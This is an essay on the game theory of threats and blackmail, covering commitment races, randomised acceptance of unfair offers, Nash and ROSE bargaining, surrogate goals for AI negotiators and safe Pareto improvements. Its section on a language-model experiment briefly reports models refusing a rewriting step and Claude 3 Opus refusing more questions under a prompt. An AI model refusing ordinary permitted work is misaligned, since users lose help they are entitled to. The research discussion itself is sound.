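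Hiring a torturer who enjoys the work makes the threat to punish silence credible, but it undermines the promise to stop once the suspect talks. The interrogator may also dismiss the torturer once the suspect seems innocent. Having a harsher method available can backfire, because a suspect who might talk to avoid sleep deprivation has less reason to do so if talking would lead the interrogator to try waterboarding. An extreme punishment can weaken a threat if the threatener can't credibly promise not to use it after the target complies. Paying for information works better, because the interrogator gets something for each payment and has no reason to stop paying.

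This gives targets an advantage, because the mayor needs only one commitment, to refuse, while the boss needs two. But the advantage disappears if a single device can enforce both of the boss's commitments. A smart contract could publish the secrets if no payment arrives by Friday and destroy the only copy if it does. The advantage also matters less when the punishment is extreme. If refusing would cost the mayor 1,000,000, she would do better to pay 10 even if she expected the boss to return thousands of times.

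### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky and others expect sufficiently capable agents to avoid commitment races. On this view, a sensible agent works out what would be fair and responds to any greater demand so that the other side gains nothing by making it, for example by accepting it only with a carefully chosen probability. The agent ignores how firmly the other side has bound itself. An opponent therefore gains nothing by committing earlier or thinking one step further ahead, so capable opponents won't bother.

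DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but denies that this argument shows they will. The policy protects a target if its opponent chooses his policy in response, but the target can't assume he will. It has deliberately avoided choosing its own policy in response to his, and he may do the same because he believes many agents will comply with a demand that nothing can change. He could even adopt a rule of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his. Targets that responded to incentives would then adopt his idea of fairness, for the same reason he was supposed to adopt theirs.

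Policy-based decision theories don't remove the difficulty, because a threatener can use them too. DiGiovanni argues that if both sides refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are back in a game of Chicken in which neither can see the other's choice. Each will hold firm if its original beliefs made it confident enough that the other would give in. Those beliefs can differ, and the theories don't correct them.

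The strongest reply is that capable agents will reason alike and know it. If the target's decision to refuse determines what the threatener decides, the target need not worry that the threatener will be stubborn. DiGiovanni answers that two agents can accept the same decision theory and still differ in their evidence, their models of each other and the shortcuts they use. They may also have to bargain before they are fully capable. Even if they reason identically, their different roles allow more than one outcome. The target could refuse and the threatener stay away, or the threatener could threaten and the target give in. Even an agent that didn't know which role it would have might prefer the second outcome, if it gave equal weight to the threatener's 20 and the target's 10.

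### What might break the tie

If the logic of precommitment applies equally to threateners and targets, any advantage for one side has to come from something else. An alliance of targets might provide it. Most agents would rather live without threats, and they could agree to retaliate against anyone who carries one out, which would make threats less profitable.

Landis and Schwartzbach's work suggests that the timing of the alliance is crucial. In one of their games, a player forces another to comply by threatening to give the next move to a third player, who would do harm out of self-interest. The threat fails if the third player has already committed to a milder move in that situation, but it succeeds if she can commit only after the other two, because everyone knows she would then do what suits her. An ally who promises help after the boss has bound himself is too late to keep him away.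 Threateners can form alliances too, though they may find it harder to trust one another.

Another possible tie-breaker is what Schelling called a focal point, an outcome people expect because it stands out. Leaving each other alone stands out more than any particular ransom, and it requires no agreement about how much to pay. This favours the target in plain blackmail. It helps less when the two sides already have something to divide, as in the land example, where either solution could plausibly seem the natural one. DiGiovanni thinks fair demands will usually be more common than aggressive ones, since more agents will accept them, but doubts that the risk of conflict will deter every powerful agent. Agreements that make a clash less harmful, such as safe Pareto improvements, would therefore still be useful.

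History may matter more than either factor. If more than 20 targets in 21 refuse everyone, threateners who bind themselves do worse than if they hadn't, so they should become rarer, which makes refusing safer. But once more than one threatener in ten has bound himself, a target does worse by refusing everyone than by giving in, and each target that gives in makes binding more profitable. Both situations can sustain themselves, so a target's best policy depends partly on which one it starts in.

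## Accepting bad terms with a calculated probability

A target could give in some of the time, rather than always or never, but rarely enough that making the demand isn't worthwhile. If someone threatens it anyway, the target then has some chance of escaping the punishment.

### Dividing ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a split of $10, which a responder accepts or rejects. If she rejects it, both get nothing, and they never play again. By backward induction, she should accept $1, so he should offer $1, but people don't play this way. According to *Ultimatum Game* (2016), responders almost always accept $5 and reject offers more often the lower they are, and 85% of proposers offer at least $4. In experiments described in CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, nobody accepted an offer of zero, and almost half of the Kenyan farmers who took part rejected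 offers of 30%.

A responder known to reject anything below $5 will get $5 from a proposer who only wants as much as possible. But she gets nothing from one who thinks $4 is fair, or who has bound himself to offer $4. She can do better by sometimes accepting low offers. An offer of $4 leaves the proposer with $6, so if she accepts it with probability just under 5/6, he expects just under $5. An offer of $1 leaves him with $9, so she accepts it with probability just under 5/9.

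| Offer | Proposer keeps | She accepts just under | Her average | His average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 | just under $5 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 | just under $5 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 | just under $5 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 | just under $5 |

The proposer's expected payoff is never more than the $5 he could have had from an even split. If the responder sets the probability slightly further below the limit for worse offers, his expected payoff also falls slightly as he offers less. This is true whether or not he has bound himself to an offer, so he gains nothing by binding himself. A proposer can use the same method against a responder who insists on $9, by offering her $9 with a probability just under 5/9 and otherwise offering an amount she will reject.

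Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. Suppose two players get 8 each if they don't cooperate, and one of them thinks 12 each would be fair. She should refuse a deal that gives her 9 and him 14, but she can accept one that gives her 10 and him 11. She can also respond to any unfair offer by accepting it with a probability low enough to bring his expected payoff below 12. Yudkowsky later included this random version in an online novel, *planecrash*, where children learn it by dividing sweets. Mikhail Samin's 2024 exposition extended it to threats and commitments.

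The method deliberately wastes some money, and some waste may be unavoidable. *Ultimatum Game* mentions Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both capture all the available gains and leave nobody with a reason to lie about their preferences.

### Applying the rule to threats

Samin tries the rule on a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average. If one driver instead binds himself to go straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The 3% chance of a crash then brings the first driver's average below the 2 he would get from the coin toss.

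The other driver can give way so often because a crash is terrible for both of them. In the running example, the threatener loses only 1 by punishing, so the target could concede at most 1 time in 21. If the threatener makes the threat anyway, the target has a 1 in 21 chance of losing 10 and a 20 in 21 chance of losing 100. Its expected loss is about 96, hardly better than the 100 it would lose by always refusing.

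| Threatener's loss from punishing | Target can concede at most | Expected loss if the punishment is 100 | Expected loss if the punishment is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 96 | 952,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 55 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 83% | 25 | 167,000 |
| 400 | 95% | 14 | 48,000 |

The rule therefore works well for disputes over shares. A responder who turns down $4 gives up $4 and costs the proposer $6, so a few rejections are enough to deter the proposer. By contrast, a blackmail victim who refuses loses 90 more than one who pays, while the blackmailer loses very little. If a ransomware attacker loses nothing when a victim refuses, the permitted rate of concession is zero, so the victim must always refuse.

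The random rule also helps little against threateners who have already bound themselves. With a punishment of 100, always refusing was worthwhile only if fewer than 10% of threateners were already bound, and the random rule raises that limit to 10.4%.

### Different ideas of what is fair

The rule requires a fair split but doesn't define one. In 2013 Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of fairness, because utilities have no common scale. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalises the idea, gives each player a set of outcomes which that player considers fair. Even when the prize is easy to count, an equal division may not be fair. Suppose two children earn 12 sweets by solving a puzzle, and the effort is as bad as losing 3 sweets for the first child and 1 for the second. Their joint gain is 8 sweets, so for each to gain 4, the first must get 7 sweets and the second 5.

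The reply is that people who honestly disagree about what is fair waste less money under this rule. Suppose both players of the ultimatum game think they deserve $6. The proposer offers $4, and the responder, who thinks the proposer deserves only $4, accepts with a probability just under 4/6. The proposer then averages about $4 and the responder about $2.67, so they waste about a third of the money, while a flat refusal would have wasted all of it. But if they disagree about many things at once, they could end up rejecting nearly as many deals as they would with flat refusals. They could revise their ideas of fairness after repeated rejections, as the children in the novel do, but anyone who does this with a stranger gives the stranger a reason to hold out.

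A responder who uses the method to seek more than a fair share can end up with less. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay on using the rule at work, suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. The proposer would then do best by offering two-thirds of the money, about $6.67, but the responder would accept only 44% of the time and average less than $3.

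A plan to reject unfair offers isn't a threat by the no-proposal baseline, since a rejection only leaves the proposer where he started.

### Proposers who come back

The calculation assumes that a rejection is final. Suppose instead that the proposer can make another offer. He first asks for $9, which the responder accepts just under 5/9 of the time, and if she rejects it he proposes an even split. He averages about $7.20 and she averages about $2.80. If he instead raises his offer a dollar at a time from $1 to $5, he averages about $8.30, because each step gives her another chance to accept a bad deal.

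She could stop this by refusing every later offer, including fair ones. But people sometimes have good reasons to come back, as when a buyer tries another seller and finds the price higher than he expected. If she refuses to deal with him again, both lose a worthwhile trade, but if she agrees, others can pretend to have learned something new. Samin suggests that she reject all early offers, explain the rule, and randomise only when the other side has made its last offer, which works if she can tell which offer is the last.

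Blackmail raises the same problem, because a blackmailer loses almost nothing by repeating his demand instead of carrying out the punishment. A target that chose at random whether to give in each time would eventually do so. It has to choose at random once and apply the result to all of that blackmailer's later demands.

### Hidden payoffs and easy targets

To calculate the right probability, the target has to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Suppose the target believes he would gain 20 from a concession, and therefore concedes one time in 22. If he would actually gain 100, he expects to make about 3.6 by threatening. Samin advises refusing outright when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, and otherwise conceding only as often as the target is sure is safe.

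The deterrent also depends on the proposer's other opportunities. Yudkowsky noted that selling someone half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter him if he can buy the other half next door on the same terms. Likewise, a proposer who can offer $4 to one responder after another will eventually find one who accepts, and he will keep $6.

He may also be unable to tell a careful target from one who gives in more easily. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, most responders accept an offer of $3 with a probability of 70%, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. But some accept it 90% of the time, which gives him an average of $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is of the easier kind, offering $3 to everyone earns him more on average than offering $5. In the running example, if careful targets concede one time in 22, threatening everyone becomes worthwhile when only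 slightly more than one target in 441 always gives in. The careful targets would then have to concede less often to make up for the others.

### Proving that the dice are real

A target that rolls "refuse" after receiving a threat has a good reason to roll again. The threatener sees only whether the target concedes, so he may doubt that it rolled at all. A policy of flat refusal is easier to check, because a single concession disproves it. But a target that follows a rule of conceding one time in 22 has a 37% chance of conceding at least once in ten threats, and an observer can't easily tell from its record whether it followed the rule or gave in out of fear.

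*Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand example of this difficulty. An employee told his boss that he would stay for certain if he got the top rating in his annual review, with 90% probability if he got an average one, and with 50% probability if the firm put him on a plan for poor performers. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. He hadn't let his boss watch, because a bad roll would have given the firm early notice that he was leaving. He had offered to publish a cryptographic hash of a number in advance, so that his boss could later check that he hadn't changed the number, but no one thought this was necessary. With a real opponent, both sides would have to contribute to the number, or he could pick one that suited him.

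His boss was used to working with probabilities. One reader warned that in most workplaces a scheme like this would lose him his colleagues' trust.

### Nash's model of threats

Bargaining theorists have also asked what two sides would agree on if each could hurt the other. Nash (1953) extended his earlier bargaining solution to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes Nash's model as a two-stage game. First, each player independently chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine what each player gets if they fail to agree. The players then divide the gains from agreeing by the Nash bargaining solution. They always agree, so nobody carries out a threat, but each chooses the threat that most improves his final share.

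If the players can pay each other money, each gets their payoff from disagreement plus half of what they jointly save by agreeing. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are in dollars, so that without an agreement the target loses $100 and the threatener loses $1. Agreeing saves them $101 in total, which leaves each $50.50 better off than without an agreement. The target therefore pays the threatener $49.50 to avoid punishment. If the punishment cost the target $1,000,000 instead, the target would pay almost $500,000.

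Threats can retain this influence even when players haven't committed to carrying them out. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two people bargain over many rounds, can sign enforceable contracts, and each have a small chance of being a type that mechanically follows a fixed strategy. A player can secure almost all of the share that Nash's model gives her by imitating a type that always demands this share and carries out Nash's threat until the other side gives in. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's single encounter.

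### Bargaining solutions meant to ignore threats

A rule like Nash's rewards people for finding new ways to hurt each other. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* gives the example of someone who gains the power to do something he doesn't care about but that another person would pay $1,000 to prevent. He can now demand $500 for not doing it.

Diffractor traced the problem to the assumption that having more options can never leave a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel gets the right of way, but if someone fits one, the other driver can start asking him to swerve. Diffractor therefore suggested that the outcome if talks fail should be one where each side does what is best for itself, given what the other does. The threatener in the running example would then gain nothing from his threat unless he had already bound himself. But many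 games have several such outcomes, with no principled way to choose between them.

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a more definite solution, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. For two players who can pay each other, it works as if a coin toss decided who had the initiative. The player with the initiative chooses a move, assuming the other will respond in their own interest, and pays just enough to get a response that is better for the two overall. The other player then claims any remaining gain. Each player's ROSE value is their average payoff over the two results of the toss.

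Suppose a farmer lives upstream from a woman who breeds fish, and she can't do anything to him except pay him.

| What the farmer does | Farmer | Fish breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Grows a thirsty crop | $41 | $0 |
| Grows a crop that needs less water | $30 | $40 |
| Grows the thirsty crop and poisons the river | $40 | −$60 |

Under Nash's model, the farmer threatens to poison the river, and she pays him $55 to grow the second crop. He ends with $85 and she loses $15. Under the ROSE value, she pays him $11, which brings his total to the $41 he could have earned by looking after his own interests. She keeps $29, and the threat to poison the river doesn't affect the outcome.

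A solution that ignores threats can also weaken legitimate bargaining power. If a baker has already baked a loaf and must either sell it to one customer or throw it away, the ROSE value sets the price at about a cent. One reader asked how an honest baker could make a living this way. The baker would have to agree on a price before baking.

The ROSE value withstands harm that the target suffers whatever it does, because such harm gives the target no reason to prefer one response to another. Diffractor found that it doesn't withstand conditional threats, which make every response worse for the target except the one the threatener wants. In ordinary blackmail, for example, the threatener might demand $10 and punish only a refusal. If the threatener has the initiative, the target's best response is to pay the $10. If the target has the initiative, the threatener gets nothing. The threatener's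 ROSE value is the average of these outcomes, $5.

That is much less than the $49.50 he would get under Nash's model, and it stays at $5 if the punishment rises to $1,000,000. But a larger punishment lets him demand more, and he still gets half of what he demands. If both sides became skilled at making conditional threats, the result would be close to a coin toss in which the winner gets whatever he wants. A follow-up comment on the proposal reported a different solution that provably withstands conditional threats, though much of it still needed working out.

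Diffractor hadn't shown that the ROSE value follows from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. A target can propose using it, but a threatener who expects $49.50 under Nash's model has no reason to accept $5.

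## Redirecting a threat to something that does not matter

Most of the methods so far change how often a target gives in, and when they fail the target suffers the full punishment. A target can instead adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats that would otherwise be aimed at what it really values. It can then go on giving in as often as before, but with any punishment meant to fall on something that doesn't matter.

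Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The Center, where he then worked, looks for ways to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. Baumann published the first account a year later, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. She hopes that Bob will now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he makes it, she will be appalled but still alive.

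People can't easily rewrite their own goals like this, but someone who has an AI system negotiate for her may be able to choose its goals.

### How the substitution works

Suppose an AI agent acts for a politician who also owns a business. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless she suspends her campaign. She could have prepared by making the agent care as much about a rival burning $100 of his own money as about a rival spending $100 to hurt her, and letting rivals see this. The rival can then threaten to burn $100 unless she suspends her campaign. The agent gives in to this threat exactly as often as it would have to the threat of advertisements. If it refuses and he carries out the threat, he is $100 poorer and her business is unharmed.

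In the running example, suppose the target gives in to 60% of threats and the threatener punishes every refusal.

| | Target's average loss | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threat, punishment of 100 | 46 | 11.6 |
| Ordinary threat, punishment of 1,000,000 | 400,006 | 11.6 |
| Threat against the surrogate goal | 6 | 11.6 |

The target's loss in the last row doesn't depend on the size of the original punishment, so surrogate goals help most against extreme threats, where a policy of refusal is hardest to justify.

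The threatener has no reason to switch to the surrogate threat, because both threats succeed equally often and are equally bad for him to carry out. A little doubt about the agent is therefore enough to stop him. If he thinks there is a 5% chance that it is only pretending to care about burnt money and would never give in to that threat, switching lowers his average gain from 11.6 to about 11. The agent could make switching worthwhile for him by giving in to surrogate threats just over 63% of the time. The target's average loss would then be 6.3 instead of 6, still far below 46.

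Another way to attract him is to make the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes agents that respond to a surrogate threat as they would to an ordinary threat that costs slightly more. For example, the politician's agent might take a threat to burn $98 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements.

Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a small premium may not be enough if the threatener knows things that the target doesn't. If the rival owns a newspaper, attacking the business may cost him much less than $100, so he will prefer to do that. The politician can allow for this by making the surrogate threat even more attractive, but her agent will then concede more to everyone.

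### Choosing what to care about

Baumann picked a platinum sphere of an odd size because such things hardly ever exist, so Alice won't spend her life trying to prevent them. An agent that instead hated to see money burnt might waste effort campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. It could be made to care only about money burnt to carry out a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from other deals, which is difficult.

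The surrogate also has to be separate from the original goal. If Alice chose to care about preventing murder, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening her life. Even with the sphere, he might threaten both to make it and to kill her. Baumann suggests that Alice should mind larger spheres more, without limit, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one instead.

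Ideally, threatening the surrogate would be just as profitable as threatening the original goal. If it is more profitable, Alice will face more threats. If it is less profitable, Bob may punish her for changing her goals, and he would aim that punishment at her life. A later fall in the price of platinum could also upset this balance by making the sphere a cheaper threat. Burning money is a better surrogate for the politician, since burning $100 usually costs her rival as much as spending it on advertisements.

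Other people complicate the choice of surrogate goal, because a threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives. If each of them has adopted a different surrogate goal, Bob may still prefer to threaten her life, since that pressures the whole family at once.

Baumann also considers surrogate goals that would do some good when thwarted. The politician could make her agent hate seeing rivals give money to cancer research, so that every threat carried out would fund some of that research. But the agent would also try to stop ordinary donations unless it objected only to those made as threats. Baumann thinks this version is especially easy to get wrong.

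### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal usually changes only one side's agent. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked what both sides could do together. They defined a safe Pareto improvement as a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone.

In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a negotiator to decide whether to demand it. If both demand it by sending troops, they go to war, which is worth −3 to each. The governments can instead tell the negotiators to send only unarmed delegations, and to treat a clash as if it were worth −3. The negotiators then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. But if the delegations clash, each country actually gets 1, because nobody has fought. Each government's instruction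 has to depend on the other giving the same one, or one of them could send troops against an unarmed opponent.

This argument assumes that players never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the others do, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each player's payoffs. Neither government has to estimate how likely war was, so both can accept this change even if each expects to get the desert and they would never agree on how to divide it.

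It is hard to check whether a negotiator, especially a human one, really treats a harmless clash as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore studied improvements based on promises that anyone can check afterwards. In one kind, the players first promise what they will really do for each combination of moves in a token game. They then play the game by writing down their moves, which have no effect of their own. The players keep their own goals, and a court can check whether they kept their promises.

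*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a small example, a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede outright. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving, so they normally don't concede. But conceding produces a higher combined payoff than any other outcome, and the players can share it by paying each other.

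| Moves | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players really do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery in which both dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays 4 |

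Each token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't affect which choice is best, so the players should write down the moves they would otherwise have made. Whatever those moves are, neither player ends up worse off, and a crash gives each of them a payoff of −2 instead of −9.

The players can't simply replace the crash with something pleasant. If each player got 4 when both dared, each would do better by daring whatever the other did, so both would dare. A player who had expected to dare while the other swerved would then get 4 instead of 5, so that player would have reason to reject the change.

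In the 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises to give up certain options and promises that depend on what the players would otherwise have done. If all the players can prove what they would have done, an improvement exists whenever the original game might end in a result that could be made better for one player without making it worse for another.

The 2026 paper extends token games by letting players burn money, pay each other or sell a bet to an outsider. The bet works even in ordinary Chicken, where players have no option to concede. A crash is worth −18 to the two players combined, and every other result is worth 6. The players promise never to actually crash. If both write "dare", they choose a result worth 6 and pay 24 to whoever bought the bet, which leaves each of them with −9, as a real crash would. If each player dares one time in six, as one of the game's equilibria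 predicts, the bet is worth two-thirds of a unit on average. The players sell it in advance to someone willing to gamble and split the price, so they gain whatever happens.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the other extensions on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments made improvements possible much more often and made them larger. But payments also give the players more to disagree about, because a game may have several improvements and each player may prefer a different one.

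### When agents would agree to them

Both sides gain if they adopt the same improvement, but each still has to decide whether to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this decision for agents that bargain through programs that can read each other. Each agent starts with the program it would have used anyway and adds a renegotiation clause. If both programs have this clause and their demands lead to conflict, they propose less harmful outcomes and accept one that both have proposed.

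The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two agents deciding what values to give a future AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With the added clauses, each agent makes the same demand as before, but when the demands clash, both propose to fight for control without the device.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains how much such clauses can guarantee. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to add a clause that, if everyone adds it, leaves no one worse off than in their least favourite efficient outcome. In the running example, the efficient outcomes are peace and a successful threat. The target would therefore lose at most 10, far less than 100,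 let alone 1,000,000, and the threatener would lose nothing. For example, the target could destroy what the threatener demanded instead of handing it over.

However, the threatener would no longer lose 1 when the target refused, and fear of that loss had deterred him. The result assumes that agents don't expect adding the clause to make others bargain harder against them. One argument for this assumption is that an agent can withhold the fallback from anyone who does. The Center's agenda notes that a threatener might still use a crude rule, such as demanding more from everyone who uses these clauses. One of the published algorithms offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The proof also assumes that all the agents commit independently and can verify each other's commitments, so it does not yet cover commitment races.

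An agent may also demand more once it has less to fear from conflict, much as an insured driver may take less care. Suppose it would demand 50% if it knew the other side wouldn't renegotiate, but demands 60% because it expects renegotiation. The other side then has less reason to renegotiate.

### Surrogate goals in language models

An experiment published in April 2026 tested whether language models could treat burning money as a surrogate threat. The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount. The scenarios also had versions with pointless threats, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

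The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old by the time the results appeared. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote detailed instructions about which threats to take seriously. The experiment shows how well models can carry over a given way of responding to threats, but not how sensibly they would respond without those instructions.

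The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that described the surrogate goal. For the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples) on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the third, the model checked whether it faced a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version. The fourth was the same, except that they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

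For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning the rewriting step also gave better results than the simple prompt. Without this training, GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting step, so the three-step procedure gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step procedure noticeably changed how models responded to ordinary threats.

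To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from being burnt but no one had made a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't affect GPT-4. The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on those tests.

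Every surrogate threat in the experiment had an obvious ordinary counterpart, which made rewriting easy, but real cases may be harder. For example, a politician can answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, but it isn't clear what the matching response to burnt money would be. The experiment also had no threatener who could choose between the two kinds of threat, so it didn't test whether anyone would switch.

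### What a surrogate goal leaves in place

A target with a surrogate goal makes the same concessions it would have made without one. In the running example, it loses 6 on average each time someone threatens it. The threatener gains as much as before, so he has just as much reason to make threats, and he can use the proceeds to threaten others.

The target might hope to save that 6 by combining a surrogate goal with a policy of refusal, since nobody would be hurt if refusal failed to deter a threat. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that anyone who wants to punish the refusal policy will aim at the surrogate. But once threats have moved to burnt money, the politician loses nothing by refusing and still loses 10 by giving in, so she will want her agent never to give in. A rival who foresees this will go back to threatening her business. She therefore has to leave the decision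 to an agent that really minds burnt money, and not interfere when it gives in.

Rivals also have to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. If Bob isn't convinced, he will threaten Alice's life as he would have done anyway. People often judge what others value by watching what they do, and Baumann points out that this makes a well-chosen surrogate less believable. Alice takes care every day not to die, but she never does anything about platinum spheres, because she chose a goal that wouldn't get in her way. She could prove that she is sincere by spending money on preventing spheres, but that would be a waste. Once she has the goal, she also has a reason to hide it, since people who know about it can use it against her. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it. An AI system whose goals others can inspect might avoid these problems.

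All of this assumes that the threatener wants a concession and doesn't care how he punishes a refusal. A rival who wants to ruin the politician's business for its own sake gains nothing from burning his money, so he will buy the advertisements instead.

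## The bad deals that remain

If a target will refuse every threat, and everyone who might threaten it has good reason to believe this, then premises 3 and 4 of the argument for refusing in advance hold. People who only want to profit from threats stay away, but the target still faces other bad deals.

### Paying for rescue

"Blackmail" once meant the tribute that English people living along the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for safety from raids. As the political theorist Russell Hardin explains in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993), a chieftain who protected farmers from other raiders was selling them a service, while one who protected them from his own men was extorting them. A farmer's policy of refusing to pay might discourage the extortionist, but it wouldn't lower the price of protection from other raiders, even if that price came to most of the harvest.

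The traveller stranded in the desert has the same problem if the only driver for miles asks for everything he owns. Rescue is worth 1,000 to him and his possessions are worth 300, so he gains 700 by accepting. Her proposal is an offer, since he would stay in the desert if she proposed nothing. All six premises hold, but the argument doesn't apply because the driver can profit from his situation without threatening to make it worse.

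Before the trip, he could have bound himself to pay no more than 100. He would then end up with 900 if the driver believes him and takes the 100, and with 0 if she drives on. The limit is therefore worthwhile only if more than seven drivers in nine would accept the 100. Accepting higher prices only some of the time, at random, is no better. If the trip costs her nothing, he would have to turn down a price of 300 two times in three to make asking for it no more profitable for her than asking for 100. Carrying a radio would help more, but he has to pay for it even if the car never breaks down.

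The baron's offer to sell the countess the letters that would disgrace her has a similar structure, since a newspaper will buy them if she refuses. Hardin points out that the target can't rely on such a deal unless a court would enforce it, because the seller could take her money and publish anyway. Even an enforceable contract binds only one seller, and another may have the same information. Banning these sales saves the target from paying, but if newspapers can still buy the story, she loses her chance to suppress it.

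### Getting round the policy

A target may decide that very small demands aren't worth refusing. Suppose it gives in whenever it would lose less than 1. A threatener who finds this out can demand 0.9 every week, and the target then loses about 47 a year. Premise 1, that the target can recognise the proposals it means to refuse, fails here because the target judges each demand separately and misses the large one they add up to.

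The target could keep a running total for each threatener and refuse once the total reaches 1. This requires good records, and a threatener can evade them by sending a different person each week. A threatener can't exploit a limit of zero, but a target that refuses even the smallest demand may suffer an extreme punishment over something worth 0.9.

A threatener can also make his threat look like a warning. In Hardin's analysis, a blackmailer with no buyer for his information has no reason to publish it after a refusal, though publishing would cost him almost nothing. He could therefore find a newspaper that will pay, then truthfully tell the target that he will sell the story unless she buys it. By the no-proposal baseline, this is still a threat if he approached the newspaper only to put pressure on her, but it is a warning if he would have sold the story anyway.

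She can tell a real warning from blackmail only if she knows why he went to the newspaper, and he may be the only one who knows that. Refusing a real warning would harm her badly, but if she treats every unclear case as a warning, more blackmailers will look for a newspaper first.

Some threats come from people who have no power to withdraw them. For example, a clerk tells a customer that the company will close his account unless he pays a new fee. She can't change the terms, so he should ask whether her managers would have introduced the fee if they had expected customers to refuse it. If not, the managers are making a threat, and his policy of refusing threats should cover it.

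But the managers wrote the rule for all their customers before this one complained, so premise 5, that the threatener hasn't already bound himself, is false. If most customers pay, one who refuses just loses his account. Customers could agree to refuse together, but they would have to organise before the managers made the rule, and some would lose their accounts if the refusal didn't work.

### People who have made no commitment

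A blackmailer who knows the mayor can't give in could send his demand to her husband, who would be just as embarrassed but has never visited the hypnotist. The husband pays 10 from their joint savings. Premise 3, that the target will refuse, holds for the mayor but not for her husband. Argentina's guerrillas similarly switched from targeting the government to targeting corporate executives.

The couple could commit together. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets might pledge to support one another, but notes that each has a reason to leave the work to others. A joint policy also exposes the husband to a punishment he would have paid to avoid.

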